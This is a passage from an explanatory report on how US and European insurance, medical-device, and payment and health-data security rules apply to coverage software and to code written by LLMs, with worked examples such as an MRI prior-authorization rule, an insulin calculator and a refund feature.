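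A better opportunity is the on-site readiness review that the state must carry out before a new plan starts work. MACPAC suggests that states could ask for a demonstration of the plan's technology. A state could bring its own test patients, such as one with exactly six weeks of treatment, and see how the program handles them. This would take an afternoon, and the state would not need to read any code.

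People in the field disagree about whether such rules should cover simple algorithms. Interviewees from several groups warned that unclear definitions could burden basic clinical flow charts with regulation or leave riskier AI systems with too little. Advocates for patients and providers wanted a broad definition. The coding error that denied care to many people in one state supports their view, and MACPAC cites it as evidence that simple algorithms can fail too.

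A sensible rule could cover both predictive models and if-then programs but require different tests for each. Checking for unrepresentative training data makes sense for a predictive model, whereas an if-then program needs boundary tests and a comparison with the policy.

The recommendations on denials cover only decisions about medical necessity, which leaves a possible gap. One state told MACPAC that its system automatically denies some requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information. If a plan treated a chart as "incomplete" because it did not mention a warning symptom, software could deny the MRI request without any clinician seeing it. An auditor should check how the program separates administrative denials from medical ones.

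### Employer plans and "full and fair" review

Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) exempts these plans from most state insurance laws. It requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what this means when a plan uses AI, according to KFF.

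The department's claims regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, dates from 2000 and does not mention AI. Even so, several of its requirements come close to describing an auditable process:

- A denial must give the specific reason and refer to the plan provision behind it.
- If a health plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or protocol, it must provide that rule or offer a free copy.
- The plan must have safeguards to verify that decisions follow the plan documents and, where appropriate, treat similar claimants consistently.
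- On appeal, a different person must decide afresh and, if the denial involved medical judgement, consult a health professional.

CMS and ONC note that individual exchange plans generally have to follow the same procedures.

Fixed code is well suited to the consistency requirement because it gives the same result to patients with the same recorded facts. But errors in those records could still lead to different results for similar patients.

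The regulation also entitles patients to copies of the documents relevant to their claims, but it does not mention source code. A patient could argue that an if-then program is an internal rule on which the plan relied. The plan could answer that the written policy is the rule and that the program only carries it out. That answer is much weaker if the code contains something the policy does not, such as a decision to count weeks from the first session.

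The Labor Department has shown some interest in automated denials. It alleged that a large claims administrator broke ERISA's rules by denying claims in bulk without evaluating each one, though KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The case has since settled.

In October 2026, five employers, including Amazon, Google and Meta, also pledged to reform prior authorization in their self-funded plans (LaPointe, 2026, *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*). A pledge like this may speed up decisions, but patients generally can't enforce it as they could a regulation.

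### Which state laws cover a program without a model?

By December 2025, seven states had passed laws on automation in prior authorization, by MACPAC's count. Indiana's law requires plans to publish statistics and explain denials. The other six require human review of denials but differ in which software they cover. The last column of the table shows how each law would probably apply to if-then code that was written by an LLM but contains no model.

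| State | Software covered | Main requirements | If-then code written by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | AI and rules-based algorithms | A licensed clinician decides; tools must use the patient's own clinical information; regulators may audit them | Covered |
| Illinois | AI and rules-based algorithms | A clinician of the same kind reviews denials; automated denials need objective, accredited criteria | Covered |
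| Texas | AI and rules-based algorithms | Software may not make a denial; the insurance commissioner may audit it | Covered |
| Arizona | AI only | A licensed provider reviews each denial individually | Probably not covered as AI |
| Maryland | AI only | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial; quarterly accuracy reviews; audits | Probably not covered as AI |
| Nebraska | AI only | A physician or clinical peer makes every denial; public disclosure of AI; audits | Probably not covered as AI, but denials still need a physician or peer |

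The California, Illinois and Texas laws apply to algorithms, including if-then programs, whether a person or an LLM wrote the code.

In the AI-only states, an insurer has a good argument that the released program is ordinary software. It contains no model and draws no inferences, and a programmer could have typed the same text. The state laws, as MACPAC summarises them, regulate the tool that a plan uses to review requests, not how somebody made it.

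A regulator could reply that an LLM chose the wording of the rule and may have introduced the errors that the law was meant to prevent. The federal definition of AI partly supports this argument, because it begins with machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". But the definition goes on to describe systems that build models by automated analysis and use them to draw inferences, which the MRI program does not do. The insurer probably has the stronger argument, though the outcome would depend on the exact wording of each statute.

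The insurer's case is much weaker if any part of the process still uses a model. In the GLP-1 workflow, an LLM reads every chart, so a plan using this workflow would have difficulty convincing Nebraska's regulators that it does not use AI, even though the last step is an if-then test.

It is also weaker if an LLM automatically rewrites the rules whenever accuracy falls, as Trooskens and colleagues propose for parts of their programs. The model would then influence how the plan treats patients from month to month, even though it never decides an individual case.

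An insurer that operates in many states would do best to treat all such code as covered. This adds little work, because clinicians should review the denials anyway and fixed code is relatively easy to audit. The insurer should also make sure its contracts with software vendors let regulators inspect the code. Texas regulators may do so at any time, according to KFF.

California may restrict approvals more than most insurers expect. MACPAC's table describes its law as requiring a licensed provider to make all final approvals as well as denials. If that is right, the MRI program could recommend an approval there but not issue one. An insurer should check this with California's regulators before it automates approvals.

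KFF's map of state laws, which runs to 28 April 2026, also includes Alabama, Utah and Washington. Alabama insurers that use AI for prior authorization must base decisions on the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the public, the state insurance department, providers and patients. Washington requires them to use it fairly and equitably. Almost all state laws focus on decisions about medical necessity, so they don't necessarily cover a refusal on other grounds, such as a treatment that the plan excludes for everyone.

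### Insurance regulators and federal preemption

Many states also rely on guidance under their existing insurance laws. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin applies to every kind of insurance that states regulate. Under it, insurers should have written policies and controls for AI, and decisions made with AI must comply with the same laws as any other decisions.

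Under the bulletin, regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor developed, tested and used an AI system or predictive model. An if-then program may be neither, but the LLM that wrote it is an AI system. An insurer should therefore expect questions about how the code was written and keep the prompts, the test results and the names of the people who approved it. According to MACPAC's June 2026 report, the NAIC was piloting a tool to help regulators find uses and weaknesses of AI in insurance, including in prior authorization.

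Federal preemption could remove some of these state protections, as ERISA already does for self-funded employer plans. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In a legislative framework released in March 2026, his administration asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave states free to enforce general laws, such as those against fraud.

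In May 2026, KFF still considered it unresolved whether the federal government could override state consumer protections in this area. A 2025 attempt in Congress to ban state regulation of AI for ten years had failed. The framework is only a set of recommendations.

Laws that single out AI are the most exposed to preemption. A general requirement that a clinician make medical denials does not depend on a definition of AI, so it would be harder to challenge as an AI law. An insurer that dropped clinician review because it expected preemption would be taking a considerable risk.

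### The European comparison

European law gives people a more direct right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

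The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, the insurer could tell the man who wanted the MRI scan that one more week of treatment or a warning symptom would have led to approval. Sending him eleven lines of code might not satisfy the court, even though every line is accurate.

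If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The right to an explanation covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It may not apply where a clinician actually makes the decision, but it might still apply where the clinician merely signs what the software proposes.

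The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. People affected by certain decisions can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

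The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare services. It does not name private insurers' decisions on claims, so many of the programs discussed here might not be high-risk even if they counted as AI.

Whether they count is a close question. The Act's recitals exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". If an LLM only translated the plan's six-week rule into code, people arguably defined the rule. If the decision to count from the first session came from the LLM and nobody reviewed it, it is harder to argue that people alone defined the rule. A signed traceability matrix would be useful evidence.

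### Does any rule require traceability to a line of code?

Trooskens and colleagues claim that their system's decisions can be traced to a line of code. This traceability is useful, but none of the American or European rules described above requires it. An insurer could comply with most of them using only paper files.

An insurer may hear broader claims from vendors. The table compares four claims that a vendor might make with what the rules require.

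| Possible claim | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| "Regulators require every decision to trace to code" | A specific reason, the criteria behind it and, in many programmes, an expert reviewer |
| "Coverage software must be deterministic" | Fidelity to posted criteria in Medicare Advantage; safeguards for consistent treatment under ERISA |
| "A clinician signs every denial, so the system complies" | In Medicare Advantage, a decision based on the patient's own history, notes and doctor's recommendations |
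| "Our code contains no AI, so AI laws do not apply" | California, Illinois and Texas also cover rules-based algorithms |

A trace to the code can still be the best evidence for something the law does require. If a regulator asks whether a Medicare Advantage plan applied its posted criteria, the plan can show the clause, the line of code that implements it and the facts that line used. Without a trace, the plan may have to ask its staff what they think the software did.

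The trace can also help the patient. If it shows the program rejected six weeks of home exercise because of a lookup table the plan never posted, her lawyer will have the evidence to challenge the denial.

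## What do medical-software rules ask of code written by AI?

Most coverage software falls outside US medical-device law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its makers intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but in 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers software "for administrative support of a health care facility", including handling claims and billing information and determining eligibility for health benefits. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, labels such functions "likely not a device".

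The exclusion, which FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces in full, does not mention insurers, prior authorization or medical necessity. An insurer is not obviously a "health care facility", and deciding whether a patient needs an MRI scan goes further than checking eligibility for benefits. But the insurer can also argue that a program that decides who pays for a scan is not intended to diagnose or treat anyone. The insurer can probably treat its MRI program as outside device law, though insurance law still applies.

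The answer may change if the same rule advises doctors. FDA judges each function of a product separately, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated functions. If a hospital shows the MRI rule's result to doctors while they decide whether to order a scan, the software supports a clinical decision, and FDA applies a different test.

### Which clinical tools are devices?

FDA regulates only some of the AI tools used in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains when software that advises clinicians is not a device. It must meet all four of these criteria:

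1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

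Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because the stream is a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result counts as medical information. A sepsis alarm is a device because it gives a specific, urgent warning. A calculator that tells patients how much insulin to take is a device too, partly because its users are not health professionals.

Under the third criterion, FDA normally expects software to offer options instead of one instruction. In 2026 it added that it does not intend to enforce device rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of its examples, which is close to the MRI rule, software may assign patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, if a clinician reviews the recommendation.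 The same software for acute back pain after an injury would remain under FDA's oversight, because the patient might need immediate care. A hospital using the MRI rule would have to consider this limit, since new weakness in a leg can be an emergency.

The guidance is not binding, and the boundary could move again. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA issued the January changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026), FDA did ask for comments in July on how excluded software affects patient safety, for a report it must publish every two years.

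### Can the clinician review the basis?

The fourth criterion is the closest thing in US device law to a test of traceability. The table lists what FDA recommends developers give the clinician, and how a readable rule and an LLM might each provide it.

| What the clinician should get | Readable rule | LLM recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, users and patients | Easy to state | Easy for a narrow tool, harder for a general chatbot |
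| The inputs and the quality they need | A short list of fields | Often a whole chart, with no clear list of what mattered |
| The logic, data and validation, in plain language | The rule, the guideline behind it and the test results | Test results, but perhaps little about the training data |
| Facts about this patient, including what is missing | Each value beside the condition it met or failed | A written summary, which may be incomplete or wrong |

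In its examples, FDA favours software that shows its logic. It accepts a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's facts match a guideline's criteria, and flags missing information. It rejects a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases. The developer disclosed too little about the inputs and the training and test data, and nothing about which variables most influenced the recommendation. An LLM that gave only a recommendation would fail for similar reasons.

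An LLM could still pass. The FDA lets developers choose their own approach and lists AI among the methods that a product's label might describe. It also accepts a tool that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, as long as the clinician can see the studies and the basis for the ranking. An LLM that quoted the guideline and the relevant facts from the chart would also give the clinician something to check.

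Identifying the variables that influenced the recommendation would be the hard part, because a model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. The criterion could reasonably be read as requiring the clinician to review the evidence, not the model's calculations, but FDA has not said whether that would be enough for an LLM. A developer with a readable rule does not have to rely on that reading.

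Software with a readable rule can also count as a device. One of FDA's examples applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. The score might be a few lines of arithmetic, but the doctor has to act too quickly to review it properly. FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when time is short.

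Showing the logic behind a software recommendation can affect the product's legal status. Bass, Berry & Sims describe companies that display this logic, along with the data and sources, and treat their software as unregulated. Others sell similar products but keep the logic secret, which can make those products medical devices.

FDA is still working out its approach to devices that contain generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). Covington (2026) summarises the proposed framework, in which risk increases as software becomes more directive or autonomous and as the possible harm from a wrong output grows. The discussion paper concerns models inside devices, so it seems not to cover a program that an LLM wrote but that contains no model.

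### Following one safety requirement

A company whose software is a medical device must have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, making and correcting its products. Since 2 February 2026, FDA's rule, 21 CFR Part 820, has taken most of its requirements from an international standard, ISO 13485. Manufacturers usually also follow IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining medical-device software.

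A hypothetical insulin calculator shows how the records connect. Its manufacturer wants to keep it from recommending insulin to a patient whose blood sugar is already low. The numbers in the first column refer to clauses of IEC 62304.

| Stage | Record |
|---|---|
| Hazard (7.1) | Insulin given when blood sugar is low could make the patient lose consciousness |
| Risk control (7.2) | Block the dose when glucose is low |
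| Requirement (5.2) | If glucose is below 70 mg/dL, recommend no insulin and show a warning |
| Design (5.3–5.4) | The dose module checks glucose before calculating anything |
| Code (5.5) | `if glucose < 70: return NO_DOSE` |
| Tests (5.5–5.7) | 69: no dose and a warning; 70: calculate a dose; no reading: no dose |
| Proof that the control works (7.3) | Test results linked to the hazard |
| Change control (8.2) | Each later change, with its reason and approval |

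A matrix that links policy clauses to code has much the same structure, but this one starts with a possible injury, which makes it easier to notice what the requirement leaves out. Here the requirement does not mention a missing glucose reading. Someone asking how the program could hurt a patient would probably think of that case, and should then add it to both the requirement and the tests.

IEC 62304 has three safety classes, with stricter duties for software that could cause more serious harm. Following the standard is not enough to put a product on sale because, according to its scope statement on Genorma, it does not cover validation and final release of the device. The manufacturer must show separately that the finished calculator is suitable for the patients who will use it.

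The trace is also only as reliable as the documents it links. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reports that even some large companies write two versions of their software requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. An auditor could follow every link in the auditors' version and learn little about how the developers wrote the program.

The current IEC 62304 dates from 2006, with an amendment from 2015. The Johner Institute thinks the second edition may come out in 2029. It would apply to health software generally, not just medical devices. The draft defines health software as software for managing people's health or delivering care, which may leave out a program that only decides payment. A draft from July 2026 includes guidance on AI but adds no mandatory requirements for it, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company that serves drug makers.

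### Who is responsible for code that an LLM wrote?

The manufacturer is responsible for the device whether an employee, a contractor or an LLM wrote its code. BioT, which sells software for medical devices, distinguishes using AI to write code from building AI into the device. When AI is used only to write the code, BioT says, the manufacturer still ships conventional software and must show that it controlled the development process under IEC 62304.

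Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that compliance depends on evidence about the code, such as requirements, risk analysis and test results, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, adds that FDA sees this documentation and not the code. It also notes that FDA has cleared software developed in short cycles, which many people once expected the agency to reject. Those clearances are a fair precedent for a new way of writing software, but they don't show that FDA has knowingly accepted code that nobody read.

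Advisers disagree about how well people have to understand the code. StarFish Medical, an engineering firm, advises developers to discard AI-written code they do not understand, even if it works. Innolitics would often keep an AI-written algorithm and put a tested "wrapper" around it:

1. Define exactly what the algorithm receives and returns.
2. List what could go wrong and how to prevent it.
3. Write code around the algorithm that rejects bad inputs, handles crashes and blocks results outside a safe range.
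4. List the outside software libraries that the LLM used, and replace any that are insecure.
5. Test the whole program, and link every requirement to a risk control and a passing test.

For the insulin calculator, a wrapper could block every dose when glucose is below 70 and set a maximum dose. But it would not block a recommendation of six units for a patient who needed four, because both doses are plausible. StarFish Medical's rule is therefore safer for the part of the program that calculates the dose. Innolitics also recommends that the specification limit the code's length and complexity, which would give the manufacturer less code to understand.

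### Does the coding tool need validation?

Validating software means showing that it is fit for its intended use. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), final since 3 February, explains how to validate software, including AI tools, that manufacturers use to make devices or run their quality systems. It does not cover the software in the device itself, for which FDA refers manufacturers to older guidance.

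The guidance does not settle whether a manufacturer must validate an LLM that writes device code, but three of its examples help:

- **A debugger.** A programmer uses one to find faults in a quality-system program, then removes all traces of it. FDA does not apply quality-system obligations to the debugger, though it recommends checking in some proportionate way that the tool works.
- **Tools that automate testing.** If they test software used in production or the quality system, the manufacturer must validate them, usually with less effort than the software they test.
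- **Software that accepts or rejects a product with little or no human review.** FDA generally considers this high-risk if a failure could foreseeably compromise safety.

Like the debugger, an LLM that drafts code is not part of the finished product, but the comparison is imperfect because the LLM's code stays in the product. An LLM that writes and runs the tests is closer to the second example. Trooskens and colleagues describe a pipeline that releases a program once it passes four automatic checks. If a manufacturer used that pipeline for a device without human review, it would be closest to the third example.

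Validating the LLM would be difficult because it may write a different program each time. But FDA's guidance allows a manufacturer to put less effort into validating software if it tests everything the software produces, so the manufacturer could concentrate on checking each program the LLM writes. It would then need good evidence that the tests are right.

FDA's sample validation record is short enough for an insurer to copy. In it, a tester accidentally types words into a spreadsheet field meant for numbers and gets an error. The manufacturer adds a rule that allows only numbers and repeats the test. The record lists the spreadsheet's version, its purpose and risk, each test, the failure and its correction, the conclusion, and the tester's name and the date. Whoever kept a similar record for the GLP-1 program would have had to state whether anyone had tested an impossible BMI.

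### Regeneration and planned changes

Suppose the manufacturer asks an LLM to rewrite the dose module to support a new type of insulin. The LLM might move or drop the glucose check without being asked. IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to control the change and analyse its risks. The manufacturer should repeat the tests linked to the old requirements as well as the new one. The changes would also be easier to review if the manufacturer asked the LLM to edit the existing code instead of writing a new version.

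Some changes to a device that is already on the market need a new submission to FDA. A manufacturer can avoid this for planned changes if FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. Innolitics gives the example of GE HealthCare, which checks each release of its Critical Care Suite against a fixed intended use.

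A plan to update a threshold when a guideline changes might be specific enough, but a plan to let an LLM rewrite the rule whenever accuracy falls probably would not be, because FDA could not tell in advance what the new rule would do.

FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance for medical devices more generally among the agency's priorities for 2026.

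### Electronic records and signatures

21 CFR Part 11 sets out when FDA will trust electronic records and signatures as much as paper ones. It is in force, but it generally applies only to records that another FDA rule requires or that a company submits to FDA. According to the FDA guidance, Part 11 normally covers electronic evidence that a program reliably checks materials before production. It does not cover routine activity logs if the manufacturer does not need them as evidence of validation.

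The same distinction would apply to a saved conversation with an LLM. Part 11 probably applies if the manufacturer needs the conversation as evidence that it developed or validated the software properly, but probably not if the conversation is just a programmer's private experiment.

FDA's example of an electronic signature records the signer's name and role, such as reviewer or author, and the date and time. The role is particularly useful for AI-written code. When a programmer accepts an LLM's draft, an auditor learns more if the programmer signs as "reviewer" beside a record naming the model than if the programmer signs as "author".

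FDA does not enforce some of Part 11's own requirements for validating record-keeping systems. This leniency does not cover ISO 13485's separate requirement to validate production and quality-system software.

An insurer's ordinary coverage records are outside Part 11 because no FDA rule requires them. A vendor may still advertise a logging system as "Part 11 compliant". That could mean the system has good signatures and access controls, but it is not evidence that the log contains the facts needed to replay a denial.

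### Europe's draft line between deterministic and probabilistic models

The European Union has proposed a more direct restriction on AI, though it applies to making medicines, not to medical devices or insurance. Draft Annex 22 to its manufacturing rules would allow static, deterministic models in critical tasks, which are those that affect patient safety or product quality. Models that keep learning and probabilistic models such as LLMs should not be used for those tasks, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. LLMs could still be used in less critical work under the draft, as European Pharmaceutical Review notes.

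The distinction is about repeatability, not whether people can read the logic, which the draft covers in separate explainability requirements. The draft also names LLMs as a type of probabilistic model, so an LLM might fall outside the permitted group even if its output is made repeatable.

An if-then program written by an LLM contains no model when it runs, so the EU's general rules on computerised systems, Annex 11, would probably apply instead.

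Annex 22 may change before anyone has to follow it. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. The agency has since been reconsidering the exclusion of LLMs, and scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October, still describes the annex as a consultation draft.

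### Have regulators addressed AI-written source code?

No medical regulator appears to have issued a statement specifically on source code written by AI. The closest is *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter that FDA sent to a small drug manufacturer on 2 April.

A drug company used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. FDA investigators found that it had not validated its manufacturing process before distributing its drugs. The company replied that it did not know validation was required because the requirement had never appeared in the AI agent's output.

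FDA told the company that if it resumed production and used AI for such work, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear the AI's output. FDA treated the failure to review the AI-written documents as a violation of an existing drug-manufacturing rule, so it did not need a new rule about AI.

The letter concerns documents for making drugs, and device software comes under different regulations. But specifications for a drug and for a dose calculator serve similar purposes, and a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that FDA would be more lenient about unreviewed code. The company's explanation also suggests a limit to relying on an LLM for compliance advice about its own code, because the model may leave the same requirement out of both the code and the checklist someone uses to review it.

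## What do payment and health-data security rules ask of code written by AI?

A coverage program that falls outside medical-device law still has to protect patients' information, and a billing program often handles card numbers too. Vendors tend to mention three security frameworks together, as Trooskens and colleagues do in describing their templates ("HIPAA, PCI-DSS, SOC 2"). The three are different kinds of document and bind different organisations.

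| | What it is | Who has to follow it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | An industry standard for payment-card data | Organisations that handle card data or could affect its security, if the card industry requires it of them | An outside assessor, or the organisation itself with a questionnaire |
| HIPAA Security Rule | A federal regulation on electronic health information | Health plans, most providers, and companies that handle the information for them | The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) |
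| SOC 2 | An accountant's report on a company's controls | Nobody by law, though customers often demand a report | An independent accounting firm |

The current version of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS) is 4.0.1 (2024). The Council writes the standard, but the card brands and acquirers (the banks that process merchants' card payments) decide who must comply.

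In a SOC 2 report, an accountant compares a company's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company chooses whether to add other subjects, such as "processing integrity" (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months, so it is much better evidence.

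None of the three has separate requirements for AI-written code, so the ordinary ones apply. The MRI program comes under HIPAA because it reads patients' charts. It would normally be outside PCI DSS unless it connected to systems that hold card data.

### One AI-written change to a billing program

Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a scan, the patient pays $900 for it, and the insurer then pays on appeal. The hospital wants its billing program to refund her card automatically. A programmer describes the feature, and an LLM writes 80 lines of code. Under PCI DSS, the code counts as custom software because it is for the hospital's own use.

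| PCI DSS requirement | What the hospital must do | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.1 Secure development | Consider security at every stage | Written procedures that also cover code from an LLM |
| 6.2.3 Code review | Look for security flaws before release, by hand, automatically or both | The reviewer's findings and the corrections, dated before release |
| 6.2.3.1 Independent review | If people do the review, use a knowledgeable person who did not write the code, and get management's approval | The names of the author, the reviewer and the manager |
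| 6.5.1 Change control | Document the reason, the security impact and the approval; test the change; have a way to undo it | The change request, test results and recovery plan |
| 6.5.4 Separate roles | Release only reviewed and approved changes | Access settings that stop the programmer from releasing code alone |
| 10.2.2 Log contents | Record who did what, when, from where, to which data, and whether it succeeded | Log entries for people who viewed card data |
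| 10.5.1 Log retention | Keep logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available | The oldest and newest logs |

In this invented case, the reviewer finds two flaws. The refund page does not check that the bill number in the web address belongs to the patient, so a patient who changes one digit can open someone else's bill. The code also writes full card numbers to a log that programmers use to find faults. The PCI DSS guidance specifically tells reviewers to check that sensitive data does not end up in logs.

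An assessor would start with a recent change in the live system and trace it back to the documents that justify it. This traces how the code came to be released, but not why the program treated one patient as it did. Every document in the table could be in order even if the program refunded $90 instead of $900.

A SOC 2 auditor would look at many of the same records, but only for a sample of the year's changes, which might not include this one. A SOC 2 report could also address wrong refunds if it covered processing integrity, so customers should check which subjects a vendor's report includes.

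Twelve months of logs would not be enough for an insurer, which may have to defend a denial years later.

### Who counts as the author?

PCI DSS requires a manual code reviewer to be someone other than "the originating code author", and the approving manager to be neither the author nor the reviewer. It does not specify who the author is when an employee prompted an LLM to write the code.

If the LLM is the author, the programmer may review the code herself, and the hospital needs two people in all. If the programmer is the author, the hospital needs three.

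The first reading has some merit, because a programmer who reads an LLM's code hasn't seen it before and may notice slips she would miss in her own. But if she never told the LLM that patients must see only their own bills, she is likely to overlook that requirement when she reviews the code. The PCI DSS guidance also explains that separate roles make fraud harder, because two people would have to collude to hide it. Under the first reading, the only other person involved is a manager who may not have read the code.

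The hospital should therefore treat the programmer as the author and have someone else review the code. A format such as Agent Trace can label the lines as AI-written, but the record should also name the programmer.

Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual reviews, so the question of authorship doesn't arise if the review is automatic. A hospital could have one LLM write the code and another review it, or use the same model for both. The hospital would still need documented approval from an authorised party before releasing the code.

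### What the Council has published on AI

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, from September 2025, come closest to settling who counts as the author of AI-written code. They allow AI to create, test and deploy software but advise against fully automating the process. They also state that AI systems should not give management approval, because they cannot accept responsibility, and that one named person should answer for what a system does. This supports treating the programmer as the author, though the principles don't say so directly.

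A pipeline that released a program as soon as it passed four automatic checks would go against this advice. But the advice is only guidance, so an assessor would have to base a finding on PCI DSS itself.

The Council also recommends logging an AI system's prompts and reasoning where possible. The hospital should keep the prompt for the refund feature. The model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence because it may not reflect how the model produced the code.

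The Council's first guidance on AI, in March 2025, covered assessors' own use of it. Wolf & Company's *What the PCI Security Standards Council's AI Guidance Means for Assessors* says the main theme is that AI is a tool, not an assessor. An assessor could use an LLM to read the hospital's change records, but the Council warns in *New Guidance Integrating Artificial Intelligence into PCI Assessments* that AI can introduce false positives and incorrect assumptions.

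The next version of PCI DSS may be more specific about AI. The PCI Security Standards Council took comments on the current version from 3 June to 20 July 2026 and asked how the standard could support AI innovation (*Request for Comments*).

### Who opened the chart, and why was the claim denied?

The HIPAA Security Rule's audit-controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires organisations to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing or using electronic health information, so collecting logs without examining them is not enough. Unlike PCI DSS, the standard does not list what each log entry must contain.

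For the man whose MRI request failed, an access log and a decision record would hold different things.

| | Access log | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | User 4417 opened the therapy note at 14:02 on 6 April | Treatment began 2 March; six-week test failed |
| What an investigator learns | Who saw his information | Why he did not meet the criteria |
| A problem it could reveal | An employee reading a neighbour's chart | A model misreading the date treatment began |

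An insurer needs access logs to detect employees reading charts out of curiosity, and a separate decision record for each request to explain why it was approved or denied. It can link the two by putting the request number in each.

The GLP-1 example lists HIPAA in its specification, but the printed program's log does not record who or what read the chart. Other software might record that access, but an auditor would have to ask to see the record.

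HHS has proposed a stricter Security Rule. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, the changes would include multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), wider encryption and more detailed vulnerability testing. The testing could reveal flaws in AI-written code, but none of the listed changes concerns the reasons for a denial.

Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the Office for Civil Rights received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, and that more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asked HHS to withdraw it. HHS had planned a final rule for May 2026. It has since moved the date to July 2027 and now lists the work under "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Until then, the existing rule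 remains fully enforceable.

### Can a template make code compliant?

Trooskens and colleagues put regulatory constraints into templates and prompts so that new code "inherits compliance properties by default", a design principle they call "Compliance by Construction". They report no test of whether a program built this way meets HIPAA, PCI DSS or the SOC 2 criteria.

A template can do part of the work.

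| Duty | What a template can supply | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent common attacks | Database code that rejects hidden commands | Check the logic that the LLM added |
| Log access | Entries with all the required fields | Investigate suspicious entries |
| Protect card numbers | Encryption and masking | Control the keys and who can use them |
| Control changes | A form with a space for approval | Decide whether to approve |
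| Train developers | Nothing | Hold training at least every 12 months |

Constraints in a template are also more dependable than constraints in a prompt, which an LLM may not follow.

The Council's treatment of payment software is a good argument against the stronger claim. Software that an assessor has validated against the Council's own standards does not by itself make its user compliant. The assessor must still check that the user has configured it properly, and must look more closely if it has been customised. A template with new AI-written logic resembles customised software.

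A template is even less sufficient for a Type 2 SOC 2 report, because the accountant needs evidence that people operated the controls for months. A vendor can fairly say that its templates make compliance easier, but a buyer should ask which duties remain.

### How often does AI-written code have security flaws?

How secure AI-written code appears depends heavily on the test. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, the best of 11 new models, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of security tasks, and six passed between 50% and 53%. The average across more than 100 models over four years was 56%. Veracode sells security testing, and developers have since released stronger models.

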